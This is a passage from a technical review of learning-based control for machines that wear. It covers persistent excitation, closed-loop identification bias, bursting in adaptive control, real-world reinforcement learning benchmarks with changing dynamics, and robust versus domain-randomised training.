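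Changing the gain makes it possible to work out b, but adding noise does not, because the command still moves in exact proportion to x. If the worn machine runs for a while with a gain of 0.20, its factor is 0.95 instead of 0.975. Dividing the difference of 0.025 by the change in gain, 0.05, gives b = 0.5. A neural network is not exactly linear, so its log contains a little more information, though very little near the operating point.

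*Persistent excitation* is the formal name for enough variety. Let φ(k) be the vector of measured quantities that multiply the unknown parameters, here (x(k), u(k)). The data are persistently exciting if some window length N and some α > 0 exist such that, for every starting time k,

φ(k)·φ(k)ᵀ + … + φ(k+N−1)·φ(k+N−1)ᵀ ≥ α·I

Persistent excitation means that every window contains at least a fixed amount of variation in every direction. Under the policy u = −K·x, each φ is a multiple of (1, −K), so there is no variation in the direction (K, 1). Changing a and b together in that direction leaves a − b·K unchanged. *Robust Hybrid Finite-Time Parameter Estimation Without Persistence of Excitation* (2026) distinguishes persistent excitation from excitation over a single finite interval, and notes that the persistent kind is both necessary and sufficient for estimates found by ordinary gradient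 descent to converge exponentially.

A model can predict accurately even when the condition fails. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, simulated a plant with six unknown parameters and drove it with two sine waves, although identifying six parameters requires three distinct frequencies. For a noise-free plant like this one, the error of a least-squares model's one-step predictions always shrinks to zero, but the parameter estimates never reached the true values.

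### Commands that answer disturbances

Fitting a model to closed-loop logs can also produce a wrong estimate with high confidence. Suppose an unmeasured heat load warms a building's water, and each unit of cooling lowers the temperature by one degree. The controller applies four units of cooling per degree of excess temperature. A load that adds 5 degrees then leaves the water 1 degree too warm with 4 units of cooling, and a load that adds 10 degrees leaves it 2 degrees too warm with 8 units. A model fitted to this log will predict that each extra unit of cooling warms the water by a quarter of a degree.

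In the fitted model, the controller's reaction to the load appears as the effect of the cooling. Lippi describes this *closed-loop identification bias* as a particular problem for machines such as balancing robots, which need a stabilising controller to run safely during data collection. The bias arises only when a disturbance lasts, as a hot afternoon does over many control steps. If each disturbance in the balancing plant is independent of the one before, the policy has already fixed its command when the next disturbance arrives, so the command and that disturbance are unrelated.

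Varying the commands at random doesn't remove the bias by itself. In the cooling example, a random test signal with twice the spread of the load would only move the fitted effect from +0.25 to zero, while the true value is −1. Comparing both temperature and cooling with the test signal, which the load cannot influence, does remove the bias. The controller cancels most of the test signal, so each unit of it raises total cooling by 0.2 units and lowers the temperature by 0.2 degrees. Dividing the temperature change by the cooling change gives the true value of −1. Statisticians call this the instrumental-variable method, and Lippi lists it among the ways to reduce the bias. Measuring the load and including it in the model would also work.

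### The cooling models that ignored their commands

BCOOLER, the learned controller tested on two cooling plants, had too little variety in its training data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes less than a year of historical logs from the plant's rule-based controller, which was deterministic and left many settings unchanged throughout. Neural networks trained on these logs often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the plant's other measurements alone. Their average error was still low because the settings had hardly varied. But such a network predicts the same energy use for every combination of settings, so BCOOLER could not use it to choose between them.

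The team exposed the fault by changing one setting in the network's input, holding everything else fixed, and checking how the prediction changed. In one test, they took a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F and raised and lowered that setting by half a degree. In another, they changed the number of running chillers. In the mild-weather records, two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of 200 tons (about 700 kilowatts) and less at 800 tons. The early networks' predictions did not change with the number of chillers.

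The team worked out a few dozen such relationships from engineers' knowledge and from records matched for load and other conditions. They averaged the networks' errors on them into a single score, which became the main test of whether to install a new model. To improve the score, they used only 50 of the 176 available measurements and gave different predictions different inputs. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error in return for a model that responded correctly to its commands.

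Even so, the networks failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps, which use a lot of power, affected total energy use. One solution was to discard the rule-based controller's data and train only on BCOOLER's, although there was about ten times less of it. The team's explanation is that commands set by fixed rules follow conditions so closely that a network cannot separate the effects of the two, whereas BCOOLER sometimes explored. This fits the theory, but the team ran no controlled comparison to measure the benefit.

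Such tests are less reliable on a plant that wears, because they compare a model with relationships that engineers established earlier, and fouling changes those relationships. A network that had correctly learned the behaviour of a fouled chiller could score lower as a result.

### Quiet, wandering and bursts

Control engineers met this problem decades earlier in *adaptive control*, where a program re-estimates the plant as it runs and recomputes the controller from the latest estimate. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, Anderson (1985) showed that several well-known estimation algorithms could produce bursts of large motion that then died away. He proposed input signals with many frequencies as the remedy.

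In the balancing plant, for example, the data determine only that a − 0.15·b = 0.90 while the machine is quiet. Measurement noise moves the estimates along the line of pairs that satisfy this equation, and the data can't correct this movement because every pair on the line gives equally good predictions. The program sets its gain to (â − 0.90)/b̂, where â and b̂ are the current estimates. The gain is 0.15 for every pair exactly on the line, so the movement has no visible effect.

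Suppose noise puts â off the line by 0.01. The gain becomes 0.15 + 0.01/b̂. If b̂ is near its true value of 1, the gain is 0.16, which is harmless. If b̂ has drifted down to 0.005, the estimate implies that the actuator hardly works, and the program sets the gain to 2.15. The real actuator is at full strength, so the closed-loop factor becomes 1.05 − 2.15 = −1.10. The machine swings from side to side, and each swing is 10% larger than the last.

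The swings provide the missing information. With the new gain, the data give a second equation, a − 2.15·b = −1.10, and solving it with the first gives a = 1.05 and b = 1. The program then returns to a gain of 0.15, the swings fade, and the estimates can begin to wander again.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives an example without noise. The plant is y(t+1) = θ·y(t) + d + u(t), where d is a constant push that the program's model leaves out. The command is u = −θ̂·y + r, where θ̂ is the program's estimate of θ and r is the target. The estimate settles at θ + d/r, and the output then equals the target. The estimate includes the effect of the push because a constant term and a term proportional to the output can't be told apart when the output is constant.

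With this wrong estimate, the loop multiplies any deviation by θ − θ̂ = −d/r at each step. When the push is 0.9 and the target 1, the factor is −0.9, so deviations alternate in sign and slowly fade. With the learning rate in Åström's example, the resting point is stable only while d/r is below about 0.95. A slightly larger push or lower target crosses that limit. The output then oscillates widely, the effect of the constant push largely averages out, and the estimate falls back towards θ until the next quiet period. On a worn machine, a slow increase in friction could act as the push, and the output would stay exactly on target until shortly before the first burst of oscillation.

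In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory*, Anderson later listed bursting among the unexpected instabilities that theorists had to explain before engineers could trust the technology. In *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) stress that excitation must also be strong enough relative to the disturbances. Not every adaptive algorithm causes bursting, however. A reviewer of Anderson's 1985 paper remarked that the algorithms in a 1981 book by Fomin, Fradkov and Yakubovich avoid it.

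### The price of probing

The direct remedy is to add a small random test signal to the command. In the new balancing plant, a signal with a tenth of the noise variance increases the variance of x by 10%. After n steps, the standard error of b̂ is the noise's standard deviation divided by the signal's and by √n. Reaching a standard error of 0.05, about what it takes to notice a 10% loss of effectiveness, requires 4,000 steps. That is 40 seconds for an arm controlled a hundred times a second, but two weeks for a cooling plant that records data every five minutes. A signal with a tenth of that variance disturbs the plant a tenth as much but takes about four and a half months, by which time a fouling heat exchanger has changed. Test signals also make the hardware reverse its loads more often, which causes wear.

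Oveissi and Goel propose a signal that fades as the model improves. Its amplitude is

σ(k) = σ(0)·(p(k)/p(0))^β, with β between 0 and 1

where p is the largest remaining uncertainty that the estimator calculates for any combination of parameters. When p has fallen to a hundredth of its initial value, the amplitude is 25% of its initial value for β = 0.3 and 2.5% for β = 0.8. Earlier methods reduced the signal when tracking and prediction errors became small, which can happen while the parameters are still wrong. The paper proves that the new signal vanishes and the estimates still converge to the true values. A larger β disturbs the plant less but slows learning.

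The proof assumes a stable plant whose parameters never change. With the paper's estimator, p can only decrease, so the test signal would not grow again if the plant began to wear. Oveissi and Goel leave estimators that forget old data to future work.

### Remembering, forgetting and holding still

Discounting old data helps a learner track wear, but it causes trouble when the plant is quiet. *Covariance-Regulated Recursive Koopman Learning for Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Time-Varying Dynamics* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this dilemma for recursive least squares, which updates an estimate with each new measurement. If the algorithm weights all data equally, it eventually stops responding to new data and so cannot track wear. If it discounts old data while the plant is quiet, its calculated uncertainty grows without bound in every direction that the data do not cover. With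 a discount of 1% per step, that uncertainty grows about 150-fold over 500 quiet steps. The next noisy measurement that carries any information in such a direction can then change the estimate greatly.

Replaying past data avoids this by keeping the informative periods. Stored data from one period with a gain of 0.15 and another with a gain of 0.20 determine both a and b, however quiet the plant is afterwards. Adaptive control engineers call one version *concurrent learning*. *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) obtains convergence with only finite excitation, using stored data that pass a rank test, meaning they vary in every necessary direction. *Recursive Least Squares with Fading Regularization for Finite-Time Convergence without Persistent Excitation* (2025) reaches a similar result for a fixed plant. Both methods work only if the data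 varied at some time. If the machine wears, the stored data also describe its earlier condition. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) gives older data steadily less weight, but this reduces the influence of informative data as well as obsolete data.

A *dead zone* pauses the estimator when its prediction error is small. This keeps noise from shifting the estimates, but the estimator also misses any wear that leaves its predictions accurate. For example, the half-strength actuator whose closed-loop factor is still 0.90 would never trigger an update.

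Engineers can also restrict the estimates to a plausible range. In the bursting example, requiring b̂ to be at least 0.3 would have kept the gain below 0.19 and prevented the burst. But the engineers have to know the range in advance, and an actuator that weakened to 0.25 would fall outside it.

Another approach steadily pulls the estimate back towards the original model. Lazar (2026), in *Adaptive Koopman Predictive Control without Persistent Excitation via Matrix Normal Invariant Priors*, replaces each new estimate M with M₀ + ρ·(M − M₀), where M₀ is the model fitted before installation and ρ is slightly below 1. The calculated uncertainty also returns towards its initial value instead of growing without limit. Lazar proves that the estimation error stays bounded for any data, even when the plant does not move. The bound grows with the distance between the plant and M₀, the plant's rate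 of change, noise and model error. It applies to the model and does not guarantee closed-loop stability.

Lazar tested the method in simulation. In one test, a wheeled robot followed a figure of eight. It encountered wheel slip and extra friction between 30 and 75 seconds, and it stopped twice. The table gives the median position error in centimetres over 15 runs.

| Model used by the controller | Original conditions | With slip and friction | After conditions returned |
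|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.80 | 11.32 | 0.58 |
| Least squares that discounts old data | 0.97 | 5.41 | 2.84 |
| The same with a dead zone | 1.24 | 5.74 | 2.01 |
| Pulled towards the original model | 0.82 | 2.47 | 0.70 |

Every form of learning helped while conditions were different, but once they returned to normal, ordinary least squares did almost five times worse than the frozen model. In Lazar's extension of Anderson's bursting example, where both changes to the plant occur while the target is constant, least squares did about nine times worse than the frozen model. The pull can also increase error. In a simulated power station, before any fault, the error was 0.050 degrees of rotor angle with the pull, compared with 0.030 for least squares. Lazar tuned every method on simulations of the same changes, which makes the comparison fair, but an engineer couldn't expect to have such simulations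 for unknown wear.

The simulated plants returned to their original condition, as a machine does after a good repair, but a machine that stays worn remains far from M₀. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) proves, for a different algorithm, that estimates can settle without any excitation condition. They probably don't settle at the true values, but the algorithm still uses them for control.

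In the balancing plant, this can produce the right gain while hiding the wear. Suppose the actuator has fallen to b = 0.5, and a program repeatedly picks the pair (â, b̂) closest to the original (1.05, 1) that fits the latest data, then resets the gain to make the predicted factor 0.90. The gain rises from 0.15 to 0.23, then 0.26, and converges to 0.30, which is exactly right for the worn machine. But the estimates converge to â = 1.19 and b̂ = 0.96, so the model estimates the actuator's effectiveness at 96% of its original value when it has actually fallen to half.

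## What did the research on real-world reinforcement learning define and measure?

Control engineers had dealt with quiet data and drifting plants for decades before researchers tried to bring modern reinforcement learning to physical machines. In 2013, Hester and Stone listed four obstacles to using it on robots: the large amount of data it needs, the number of possible states and commands, delays, and the short time available to compute each command. Changes in the robot itself were not on the list. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues included them in 2019, in a list of nine challenges:

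1. training from fixed logs that another controller produced
2. learning on the real system from limited samples
3. large, continuous ranges of states and commands
4. safety limits that the policy should never, or only rarely, break
5. partial observability, which can look like a changing or a random plant
6. rewards that are vague, combine several aims or depend on risk
7. operators who want to understand the policy's decisions
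8. computing each command fast enough for the plant
9. delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) turned all but the seventh item on the list into simulated tests in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*.

### The fifth challenge

Wear belongs to the fifth challenge because few machines have a sensor for it. The 2020 study adds that a controller usually receives no signal showing whether its sensors are working properly. A hidden quantity such as friction can look like noise, drift or a difference between machines, depending on how the data were collected.

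Suppose the friction coefficient of the robot arm rises from 0.25 to 0.5 newton-metre-seconds over a year. Within an hour, friction varies slightly with grease temperature, which looks like noise, while the rise over the year looks like drift. If engineers pool one day of data from each of ten arms of different ages, the effect of wear looks like a difference between machines. Telling these cases apart requires the order of the entries and a label for each arm, and training programs often discard both. The two algorithms in the 2020 study store one or two million past steps and train on samples of them, so a slow rise in friction looks like random variation in the training data. At 1 radian per second, a policy that compensates for the average friction of 0.375 applies 0.125 newton-metres too much torque to the new arm and 0.125 too little to the worn one.

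A policy with memory could do better. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe two common ways to add memory. The policy can receive its last few measurements, as an early Atari program received four successive images, or it can use a recurrent network. Without noise, two successive speeds and the torque between them are enough to calculate the arm's viscous friction while it moves, but they contain no information about the friction when the arm rests at its operating point.

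The 2019 paper also proposed ways to score a policy on this challenge. Testers would draw new frictions, masses and centres of gravity for every test episode, and report the worst result as well as the average. The average alone can mislead, since a policy that earns 900 on nine machines and nothing on the tenth still averages 810. The paper also suggested running the policy under constantly changing conditions and measuring how well it adapts, which is closer to controlling a machine as it wears. As remedies, it suggested robust optimisation, domain randomisation and system identification.

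### How the other challenges make wear harder to handle

The 2019 paper measures data efficiency as the smallest amount of data with which a training method reaches a required performance. On a machine that is wearing, that data must also be collected before the machine changes much. Each training run in the 2020 study took 30,000 episodes. At ten seconds per episode on a real robot, a run would need about 83 hours of motion, not counting resets, and the robot would have worn slightly by the end. Simulated training avoids this problem by running many copies at once, but the owner of a cooling plant usually has only one plant.

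In the earlier chiller example, longer delays lower the limit on the gain g. The loop is stable with g below 1 when the reading is one step old, but only below about 0.24 when the reading is three steps old and the command takes another three steps to act. The controller must then correct more gently or accept less margin for a repair that suddenly strengthens the plant's response. The 2020 experiments found that both algorithms did worse as delays in measurements or commands grew from 0 to 20 steps. Delayed rewards did less harm. On most tasks, performance fell significantly only once rewards were about 100 steps late.

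Probing a plant for wear means sending it commands it does not otherwise need, and safety limits restrict those commands. The 2020 test suite includes limits on joint angles, joint speeds and the force on a robot's feet. In one experiment, the team combined the task reward with a reward for respecting the limits. Giving the safety reward more weight quickly reduced violations, but too much weight hurt performance on the task.

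Engineers often add a watchdog that takes over when a policy breaks a limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a policy trained without information about the limits may come to rely on the watchdog. Retuning the watchdog can then disrupt the policy's behavior, much as adding a filter to its commands can.

In the 2019 paper, training data can be logs of any mixture of past experience, so logs from a wearing machine would combine its earlier and later conditions. Training from logs was difficult in the 2020 study even when the simulated machine never changed. The team recorded partly trained policies that had reached about 75% of their final performance, then trained new policies from the recordings alone. One of the study's two main algorithms failed on all four tasks. Critic Regularized Regression, a method designed for logs, copies a recorded command only where the command seems to have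 done better than average. It performed decently on two of the tasks and failed on the other two, and larger logs made little difference.

The team then made logs with mild versions of the other challenges combined. On one task, no policy was good enough to produce a useful log. The specialised method learned something worthwhile on only one of the other three tasks.

### Four simulated machines

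The *realworldrl-suite*, software the team released with the study, adds adjustable difficulties to existing simulated tasks. The experiments used four of these tasks. In the cart-pole task, a cart slides along a track and has to swing a hinged pole upright and keep it there. The other three involve walking, with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The cart-pole has one command and the humanoid has 21.

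The team trained D4PG and DMPO, two algorithms that were among the best on these tasks at the time. D4PG uses one network to choose commands and another to predict the range of future rewards, and it adjusts the first to raise the rewards predicted by the second. DMPO samples several commands in each state, gives more weight to those with higher predicted reward, and trains the policy to imitate the weighted set. Each combination of task and setting ran for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds, and the score was usually the average over the last 100 episodes.

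In one experiment, which comes close to train-then-fix, the team trained D4PG on the unmodified machines until its performance stopped improving, then changed one physical parameter at a time and ran the finished policy again. The parameters included the pole's length and mass, the damping in the joints, the friction between feet and floor, and the size of the humanoid's head. Many of the changes made the policy fail completely, which shows that a policy that performs almost perfectly on one machine may fail on another. The experiment shows less about how soon wear would make a policy fail on a real machine, because the team chose the size of the changes to find out what mattered and didn't base them on measurements of wear.

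In further experiments, the parameter kept changing during training. The team defined four levels of difficulty for each task:

| Task and parameter | Normal value | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole length | 1.0 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.1–0.7 |
| Four-legged robot, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.25–2.0 |
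| Humanoid, joint damping | 0.1 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 | 0.4–1.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

At the hardest cart-pole level, the shortest pole tips about three times as fast as the longest, so one fixed response can hardly suit both. Three of the four parameters are lengths, which wear does not change. Only the fourth, the humanoid's joint damping, resembles a change that happens as a machine ages, and its first three levels exclude the normal value. Even at level 1, the joints have six to eight times their normal damping.

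The parameter changed in one of two ways. Under *uniform* changes, the program drew a new value from the whole range for every episode. Under *cyclic* changes, it added a random positive amount after each episode and reset the value to the bottom of the range when it reached the top. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues intended the cycle to imitate equipment that degrades until someone repairs or replaces it, and noted that the slow change might give an algorithm time to adapt.

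In both cases, a wider range slowed learning on every task. But the cycle was faster than real wear. For the cart-pole at level 1, the random amount had a standard deviation of 0.02, so the pole took about 13 episodes to grow from 0.9 to 1.1. A run of 30,000 episodes therefore contained more than 2,000 cycles of degradation and repair, whereas a real gearbox may go through only a few in its life. The final score is averaged over 100 episodes, or about seven cycles, so it does not distinguish performance just after a repair from performance just before the next one.

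### Faulty sensors

The suite can also make sensors fail. A *stuck* sensor repeats its last value for a set number of steps, and a *dropped* one sends zero. The team varied the probability of a fault from 0 to 70% and its length up to 50 steps. Both faults reduced performance considerably. Short faults did less harm when the sensor stuck than when it dropped out, although the policy lost the same information either way. This is probably because a value from one step ago is still nearly right, while zero can be believable but badly wrong. For the arm held level, for example, zero means no correction is needed.

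A separate test used random errors around the true value. None of these faults resembles slow sensor drift, because random errors average out and stuck or dropped sensors recover after a while.

### All the challenges together

A real plant has several of these difficulties at once, so the team combined them into three benchmark levels. The easy level delayed measurements and commands by three steps each and rewards by ten. It added small random errors to measurements and commands, gave each sensor a 1% chance of sticking or dropping out for a single step, and included ten meaningless extra measurements. The physical parameter varied over its level 1 range. Settings this mild had left performance close to its best when applied one at a time.

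| Task | Algorithm | No challenges | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cart-pole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged robot | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Four-legged robot | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
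| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The cart-pole and the walker lost about half their reward at the easy level, and the humanoid lost nearly all of it. The four-legged robot, the most stable of the four machines, lost the least. This fits stability theory, since the less stable a machine is without control, the less delay and error its controller can tolerate.

These figures show the risk of testing one difficulty at a time, but they are poor evidence about wear in particular, because the benchmark changes everything at once and the delays alone could account for much of the loss. The networks also had no memory. Six steps pass between a measurement and the effect of the command based on it, and a policy without memory cannot account for earlier commands that have yet to take effect. It also cannot estimate the pole's length from its recent motion. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call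 their algorithms naive baselines, not designed for these challenges, and offer the scores as a starting point for others. The scores also date from 2020, so they should not be read as a limit on what current methods can do.

### Changes that the policy cannot cause

In the 2020 suite, a schedule outside the simulated machine sets each physical parameter. The value can change between episodes but not during one. The schedules include uniform and cyclic changes, random walks, sawtooth patterns, and a one-way drift that stops at a limit. None of them depends on the states or commands.

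The suite therefore has the same gap as ordinary domain randomisation, and no hidden feedback loop can form through the hardware. For example, the fragile actuator's runaway gain could not occur in the suite, because the actuator's effectiveness would follow the schedule regardless of the gain.

An outside schedule of changes gives every algorithm the same sequence of machines. If wear depended on the policy, each algorithm would soon be controlling a different machine, and a low score could mean either poor control of an undamaged machine or good control of one that the algorithm had already worn out. An outside schedule also suits changes such as the weather or a technician's visit. With such a schedule, however, the benchmark cannot reward a policy for keeping the machine in good condition.

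Each episode also begins from a fresh starting state. A loop whose closed-loop factor has gradually risen from 0.90 to 0.99 may still score well over one short episode, even though it would move far from its operating point on a machine that runs for weeks. Total reward also does not distinguish a steady machine from one with a small, persistent oscillation, unless the reward penalises the oscillation.

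### Newer benchmarks with outside changes

By 2025, researchers had started to build benchmarks specifically for changing dynamics. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets parameters change during an episode, even at every step. The toolkit separates the schedule, which sets when a parameter changes, from the update rule, which sets how. It can also give the controller notice of a change, the size of the change, or an up-to-date model.

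In one test, the mass of the cart-pole's pole kept changing during the episode. The table gives the average reward for three methods.

| Method | With notice of the changes | Without notice |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out commands in a model before each step | 703 | 149 |
| AlphaZero, which combines such a search with trained networks | 204 | 251 |
| Double deep Q-learning, a network trained in advance | 101 | 96 |

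Notice of the change helped the pure search method most because it could then plan with a current model of the pole. The network trained in advance could make little use of it, and AlphaZero did slightly worse with it. For a worn machine, the column without notice is usually the relevant one, because nobody has measured the change. Search can control a changing machine well if somebody supplies the right model, so much of the problem for such a method is keeping the model up to date.

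The toolkit changes the parameters θ by the rule θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), t), so each new value depends on the time and the previous value, but not on the commands.

Other tests follow the same pattern with different parameters. *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) changes floor friction between 0.5 and 4.0 in 15 steps, upward in one version and downward in the other. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) comes closer to simulating wear. It gives every joint a health value, from 1 for a fully working motor to about 0 for a nearly disabled one, and the policy must infer these values from the robot's recent motion. Health can also drop during a run. But the program draws the values during training, so a joint's health does not depend on how heavily the policy has used it.

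*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) added repairs and a safety limit. Its simulated running robot, the HalfCheetah, loses its front or back leg and later gets it back, with a change every million steps. The robot must run as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. The team measured *forgetting* as the share of a policy's earlier improvement that had disappeared by the time a familiar condition returned. On a real machine, this measure would show how well a controller that has adapted to wear can still run the machine after a repair.

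A standard algorithm, PPO, earned an average reward of 2,079 but had a penalty score of 7,368 for speeding. CPO, an algorithm built for safety, cut the penalty to 496, but its forgetting was 59%, compared with 24% for PPO. One of the team's own methods penalises speeding and also discourages changes to weights that mattered in earlier conditions. It had a lower penalty than CPO, at 393, and less forgetting than PPO, at 18%, with a reward of 1,631. On a different benchmark, in which a robot arm does simple jobs such as closing a drawer without tipping a coffee mug, the same method completed only 14% of the tasks. PPO completed 89% but tipped the mug far more.

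Coursey and colleagues tell the learner when each change happens, and they leave out gradual change on the grounds that abrupt change is more challenging. That is fair as far as the size of the adjustment goes, but abrupt change is also easier to detect. A missing leg is obvious within a few steps, whereas there is no clear moment to start relearning when a joint stiffens by 1% a month. Results from tests where the learner is told about the damage may therefore not apply to wear.

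Some benchmarks for continual learning change the task but not the machine. *CRoSS* (2026) gives simulated robots a sequence of different tasks, and standard algorithms forget the earlier ones as they learn the later ones. By contrast, a controller that cools a building for ten years keeps the same task while the equipment changes.

### Benchmarks in which use causes wear

Two recent benchmarks let the policy's actions wear the equipment. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small maintenance problem, MachineRepair, whose simulator tracks wear but does not show it to the policy. Wear rises while the machine operates, and a repair removes only part of it. As wear accumulates, a healthy machine becomes more likely to degrade, a degraded one more likely to stay degraded, and repairs less effective. Two machines that look equally healthy can therefore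 differ in how likely they are to degrade, because one has more wear from past use.

The other example is MicrogridEnv, one of the environments in *Gym4ReaL*, a suite built around practical problems. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), who introduced the suite, object that the 2020 suite and others like it only imitate some real-world difficulties on artificial tasks. MicrogridEnv simulates a house with solar panels and a battery. Every hour, the policy decides how much surplus power to store and how much to sell, or how much of a shortfall to take from the battery and how much to buy. The battery ages with time and use, and the simulation runs until the battery is worn out or the recorded weather and price data end.

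The state of charge σ, which the policy receives as a fraction of a full battery, changes in each interval by

Δσ = i·Δt / C

where i is the current, Δt the length of the interval and C the battery's present capacity. Once ageing has reduced C to 80% of its original value, the same current moves the charge reading 25% further. The policy receives the charge and the battery's temperature but not C. Its own past decisions have therefore changed how the plant responds, and no measurement reports the change directly. This is a hidden feedback loop as defined earlier, except that here the simulator includes it.

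The reward includes a charge for battery ageing. Replacing the battery costs 3,000 euros and it counts as worn out at 80% capacity, so each percentage point of lost capacity costs 150 euros. This charge encourages a policy trained in the environment to limit battery wear. In tests over 28 episodes, a policy trained with PPO earned more than simple fixed rules did, though its profit varied widely. The tests compared total profit, so they do not show how much ageing reduced the policy's performance or whether the policy adjusted to it. In their overview of the suite, Salaorni and colleagues do not mark this environment as non-stationary or partially observable, although both descriptions seem to fit.

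Neither benchmark tests the stability of an operating point. MachineRepair tests decisions about when to run a machine and when to repair it. In the battery benchmark, charge changes only when current flows, so an aged battery holds less energy but does not become unstable by itself. A test of the danger described in the earlier sections would need a machine that can become unstable, parts that wear depending on the commands they receive, and no sensor for the wear.

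Behdin and colleagues come close to this with a small environment called the Rusting Pendulum, in which friction builds up in the joint. A frozen policy eventually fails there, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They still count the lack of benchmarks among the main barriers to research on learning after deployment, and note that existing benchmarks mostly add changes to tasks that were designed without any.

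### How long a test should last

Most robot benchmarks last seconds or minutes, while robots in service have to run for days, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). A robot that is reliable for minutes may not be reliable for days. For deployed robots, the survey recommends reporting the time in working order and the number of exceptions and human interventions per operating hour. These figures would show some effects of wear that reward per episode does not. For example, a robot with a failing gearbox might complete each short task as well as before but need a technician twice as often.

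Averaging the reward over a longer test would not be enough. Behdin and colleagues point out that a long-run average is a meaningful score only if it does not depend on the system's starting state, and that irreversible failures break this condition. Suppose one policy destroys a gearbox after a month and another does so after ten years. If nobody replaces the gearbox, both policies have an average reward of zero over an unlimited run.

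## Can training across many simulated machines prepare a controller for wear?

If engineers expect friction to rise or motors to weaken, they can train a policy on simulated machines in many conditions before installing it. They can optimise the policy for the machine in a chosen set where it performs worst, or for average performance over randomly drawn machines, which is called domain randomisation. A policy can also use its recent measurements and commands to infer which machine it is running, and adjust to it.

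### Training for the worst case or the average

Let R(π, p) be the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, that policy π earns on a machine with physical parameters p. Ordinary simulator training maximises R for a single p. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single machine with an *uncertainty set* U, and training becomes

maximise over π: the minimum of R(π, p) over all p in U

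Domain randomisation uses a probability distribution ρ over machines:

maximise over π: the average of R(π, p) when p is drawn from ρ

*Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits the robust version of the Markov decision process to Nilim and El Ghaoui and to Iyengar, who published it in 2005. This version can be treated as a game in which the environment responds to each command by choosing a transition probability from the uncertainty set.

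The best policy can differ between the two objectives. Suppose an arm places parts on a conveyor, and engineers can choose among three policies. The scores are invented and give the number of parts placed per hour.

| Policy | New gears | Worn gears | Badly worn gears | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 85 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Moderate | 90 | 80 | 40 | 70.0 | 40 |
| Gentle | 65 | 65 | 60 | 63.3 | 60 |

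Training on new gears alone produces the fast policy. Training for the best average performance across all three conditions produces the moderate policy, and training for the best worst-case performance produces the gentle one. On a healthy arm, the moderate policy makes 10 fewer parts an hour than the fast one, and the gentle policy makes 35 fewer. If the engineers had left badly worn gears out of the training range, both objectives would have produced the fast policy, which fails completely on badly worn gears.

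The average also depends on how often each condition comes up in training. If badly worn gears appear in fewer than about 16% of episodes, with the other conditions splitting the rest equally, average training picks the fast policy again. *Physical AI* likewise says that for real systems, a range that contains the true value is of little use if the distribution puts almost no probability near it.

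In its general form, U contains whole transition functions, and worst-case training is computationally hard for an arbitrary set of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that *rectangular* sets allow efficient algorithms. In the version of rectangularity that *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, the worst case can vary independently for every combination of state and command. For a joint, this would allow friction to be high whenever the arm has to speed up and low whenever it has to brake. A real joint has one friction curve at a time, so the policy gives up performance to guard against combinations of friction that cannot occur.

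*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares domain randomisation with two other ways to design a controller for a linear plant whose parameters are estimated from data. With plenty of data and a well-chosen distribution, domain randomisation improves at the best possible rate, as does a design that treats the best estimate as exact. Worst-case design has a weaker long-run guarantee, but it can stabilise a plant from a coarser estimate. That would be an advantage just after a plant has changed, when there are few measurements of its new condition. Guarantees for robot policies are harder to obtain. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), the known bounds on how much performance a randomised policy loses on the real machine assume a finite number of actions, whereas motor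 commands usually vary continuously.

### What a wide range costs

The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different dynamics may behave cautiously even on the nominal robot. It recommends first identifying the important dynamics as accurately as practical, then randomising only what remains uncertain.

Experiments support this advice. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares how policies trained without randomisation and with four increasingly wide randomisation ranges perform on simulated machines with altered dynamics. A narrow range often helped, but widening it could reduce the gain. The best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

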